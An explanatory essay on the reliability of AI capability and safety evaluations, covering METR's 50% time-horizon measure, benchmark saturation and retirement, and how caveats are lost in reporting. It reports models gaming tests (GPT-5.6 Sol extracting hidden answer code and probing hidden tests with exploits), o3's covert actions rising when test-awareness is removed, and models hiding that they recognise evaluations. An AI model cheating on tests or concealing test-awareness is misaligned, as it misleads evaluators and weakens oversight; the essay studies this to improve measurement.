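METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely quoted measures of AI capability, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

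METR runs each model several times on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Nothing in the formula stops *h* from being longer than every task in the suite.

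### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. It had detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests would check. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

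| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none published |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

A small invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards those attempts and 80% if they count as successes. Solving the formula for *h* gives

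*h* = 16 × (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^(1/β),

where *p* is the success rate. With β at 0.6, roughly what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, the three horizons are 8, 51 and 161 hours. The success rate only doubles, but the horizon grows twentyfold, because such a shallow curve takes a long time to fall to 50%. The two higher results also lie far beyond any task that the model attempted.

Each way of scoring cheating can be wrong. Counting it as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mostly when stuck, discarding those attempts removes failures and inflates the horizon. In METR's data, it also left several of the most informative long tasks with no results. All three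 figures depend on how much of the cheating METR found.

METR doesn't consider any of them "a robust measurement" of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so it relied more on evidence from the company under test than it would have if the outside test had worked.

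OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the summary. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

A low cheating rate alone doesn't show whether a model cheats less or hides it better. METR was reassured that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR says it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports later tests by the startup Gray Swan, different from METR's, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

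### Horizons above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart and described the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours". Since then, the chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

The cause is a shortage of long tasks. When METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured how long people took on just five of those 31, and the other lengths were estimates. No task was longer than 30 hours. A model that solves nearly everything in such a suite produces too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

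METR's March analysis shows that the top results were already fragile. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public, about 15% of the suite. Changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success instead cut the 12 hours to 9, even though that would be a better performance. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the best-fitting curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

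METR had already described the suite as "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), before the notice appeared. An update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, introduced longer tasks on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite also has more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

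METR has also corrected results it had already published, showing readers how much the figures changed and why. Its fitting software contained a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing it in March lowered recent results by up to 20%, and METR recorded the correction in a dated log on the same page as the chart. After enlarging the suite in January, METR published the old and new estimates side by side. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

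### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. It matters most in tests for deception, the speciality of the evaluation company Apollo Research. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo decided that its tests could yield little evidence about the model because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

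Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that supports this caution. Researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing its thoughts about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions (secretly doing something it shouldn't) from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who saw only the 13.2% figure would have underestimated the 24.2% rate by nearly half.

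Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't reliably measure how often it knows it is being tested. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. If both Opus 4.6 figures applied to the same transcripts, and a tester discarded every transcript in which the model mentioned being tested, the model would still have been aware in about 80% of the rest.

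Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 in Apollo's tests. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that this could mean the model is less aware of being tested or better at concealing that awareness. A rule that withholds results only when a model mentions being tested would therefore favour models that are aware of a test but don't mention it.

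Evaluators can learn more with access to the model's activations. Anthropic used probes on Mythos Preview and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken awareness. When it suppressed the internal signals of this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools. Apollo would itself benefit from that access, but outside evaluators can't repeat these experiments without it.

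OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is less monitorable, meaning that people and software can learn less about the model's behaviour by reading it. Evaluators depend on written reasoning to detect whether a model is aware of being tested and to judge whether deception was deliberate, so a reassuring result from any test that relies on that reasoning becomes weaker evidence.

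### Retiring a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that AI companies used for years to compare coding ability. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and said it was no longer useful for that purpose. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems that models often failed (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

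Faulty tests make scores too low, while problems a model has already seen make them too high, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct an old score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on 3 September, more than six months after the audit.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that the medical benchmark HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the best models and recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional. It still reports both. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores, adjusted for answer length, went from 57.7 to 57.0 on HealthBench and from 46.2 to 60.5 on HealthBench Professional. Someone who saw only the HealthBench scores might have concluded that the models had stopped improving. Reporting both lets readers see that the older test had become insensitive to improvement.

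### Comparing the notices

| Notice | Cause | Size of the effect | Where readers see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating | 11.3 to over 270 hours | In the same paragraph as the results |
| METR on long horizons | Too few long tasks | Unreliable above 16 hours | On the chart |
| Apollo on Claude Opus 4.6 | The model often said it was being evaluated | Little evidence from the tests | In Anthropic's system card |
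| OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified | Faulty tests and problems seen in training | At least 59.4% of 138 problems | In a separate audit |
| OpenAI on HealthBench | Noise hides differences between top models | Flat scores while a newer test rose 14 points | Beside the scores |

METR's notice on GPT-5.6 Sol is the most useful of these, because it shows readers how much each assumption changes the result, and they can't easily find the figures without also seeing the warning. The 16-hour notice is short enough to fit on a chart, but its warning is the same for a result of 17 hours as for one of 100. The SWE-bench audit is detailed, but someone who comes across an old score in a product announcement won't see it.

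None of the notices about particular models visibly delayed a release. OpenAI published the system card for the GPT-5.6 launch 13 days after METR's summary, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. By contrast, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns made OpenAI abandon its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer has little reason to repair a test that has stopped working if bad results can stop a release but missing results can't. Under the status scheme for live monitors, such a test would count as "unknown", and the developer would have to add safeguards until another test replaced it.

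### How qualifications get lost

Even a good notice may be lost when others quote the result. Epoch AI republishes METR's horizons, and its *METR Time Horizons* describes them as based on "the longest task that the model can complete". That omits the 50% success rate used to define the horizon, although the page explains the method correctly further down. The difference is large. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

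Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review* also leaves out the 50%, and gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. The original paper reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and added that growth might have sped up since 2024.

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles for AI models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software designed for OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software. Live Science reports both scores, but Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists the 99.9% among Astra's "genuinely striking" scores without qualifying it, even though the article is about how much supporting software can change a result.

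Transformer did better with GPT-5.6 Sol. It put the failed measurement in its headline and quoted METR's refusal to endorse the numbers. But even careful writers will compare a number with others once it is available, and Transformer described the 11.3 hours as about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, a ranking METR's data can't support.

A tester can make a result harder to misquote by including its limit in the stated figure, as in "at least 16 hours", rather than in a notice elsewhere on the page. Data files also need to flag each unreliable result, for example in a separate column, because people who download the data and draw their own charts may never see the original page.

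If an evaluator withholds a number, there is a risk that others may publish their own. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts extending METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's general index of AI capability greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Readers who see these forecasts on a chart may mistake the extrapolated points for METR's measurements.

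### When to give a range, a bound or no number

An uncertain estimate can still be informative. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12 hours literally but still concludes that her forecast was much too low. That seems reasonable, since even the bottom of the interval was slightly above the estimate of about five hours for the previous record holder, released only two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who now works at METR, also guesses that the true horizon will pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubts METR will be able to measure it.

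The trend can also be reliable when the individual results aren't. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without assuming that METR knew exactly how long each task takes people. A systematic error in those times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimated, every horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that mainly affects long tasks would not cancel out this way. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one such possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

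One of the measure's main authors takes a similar view in a January note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026). He has "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but stands by the long-run trend. How much uncertainty is acceptable therefore depends on the question. The same estimate may be good enough to show that models are improving quickly but useless for deciding which of two new models is more capable.

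Reporting a range is appropriate when chance is the main source of error and the suite's tasks still cover the whole range. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. That interval is wide, but it falls within the task lengths in the suite. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, 13 to 11,400 hours, doesn't meet the second condition because most of it lies beyond the longest task.

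If the known errors all push a result in the same direction, the tester can report a bound. If a model solves nearly every task without cheating, the tester can report a minimum length for its horizon. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the rate of misbehaviour in testing is a minimum for the rate in real use. The 13.2% rate of covert actions by o3 would have been a poor estimate of the rate in real use but, apart from sampling error, a valid lower bound.

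When a result depends on a disputed choice of method, the tester should publish the result under each choice, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and keep all of them out of the headline.

Testers should give no number when some errors raise the score and others lower it by unknown amounts, as in SWE-bench Verified, or when the only available bound is trivial. Suppose a test for deception finds none, but the model recognised the test. The result then shows only that the model deceives at least 0% of the time, which is true of every model. The tester should still report that it ran the test, why the result can't be used, and what access or new tasks would produce a usable one. If it published nothing, readers might assume that the model had passed.
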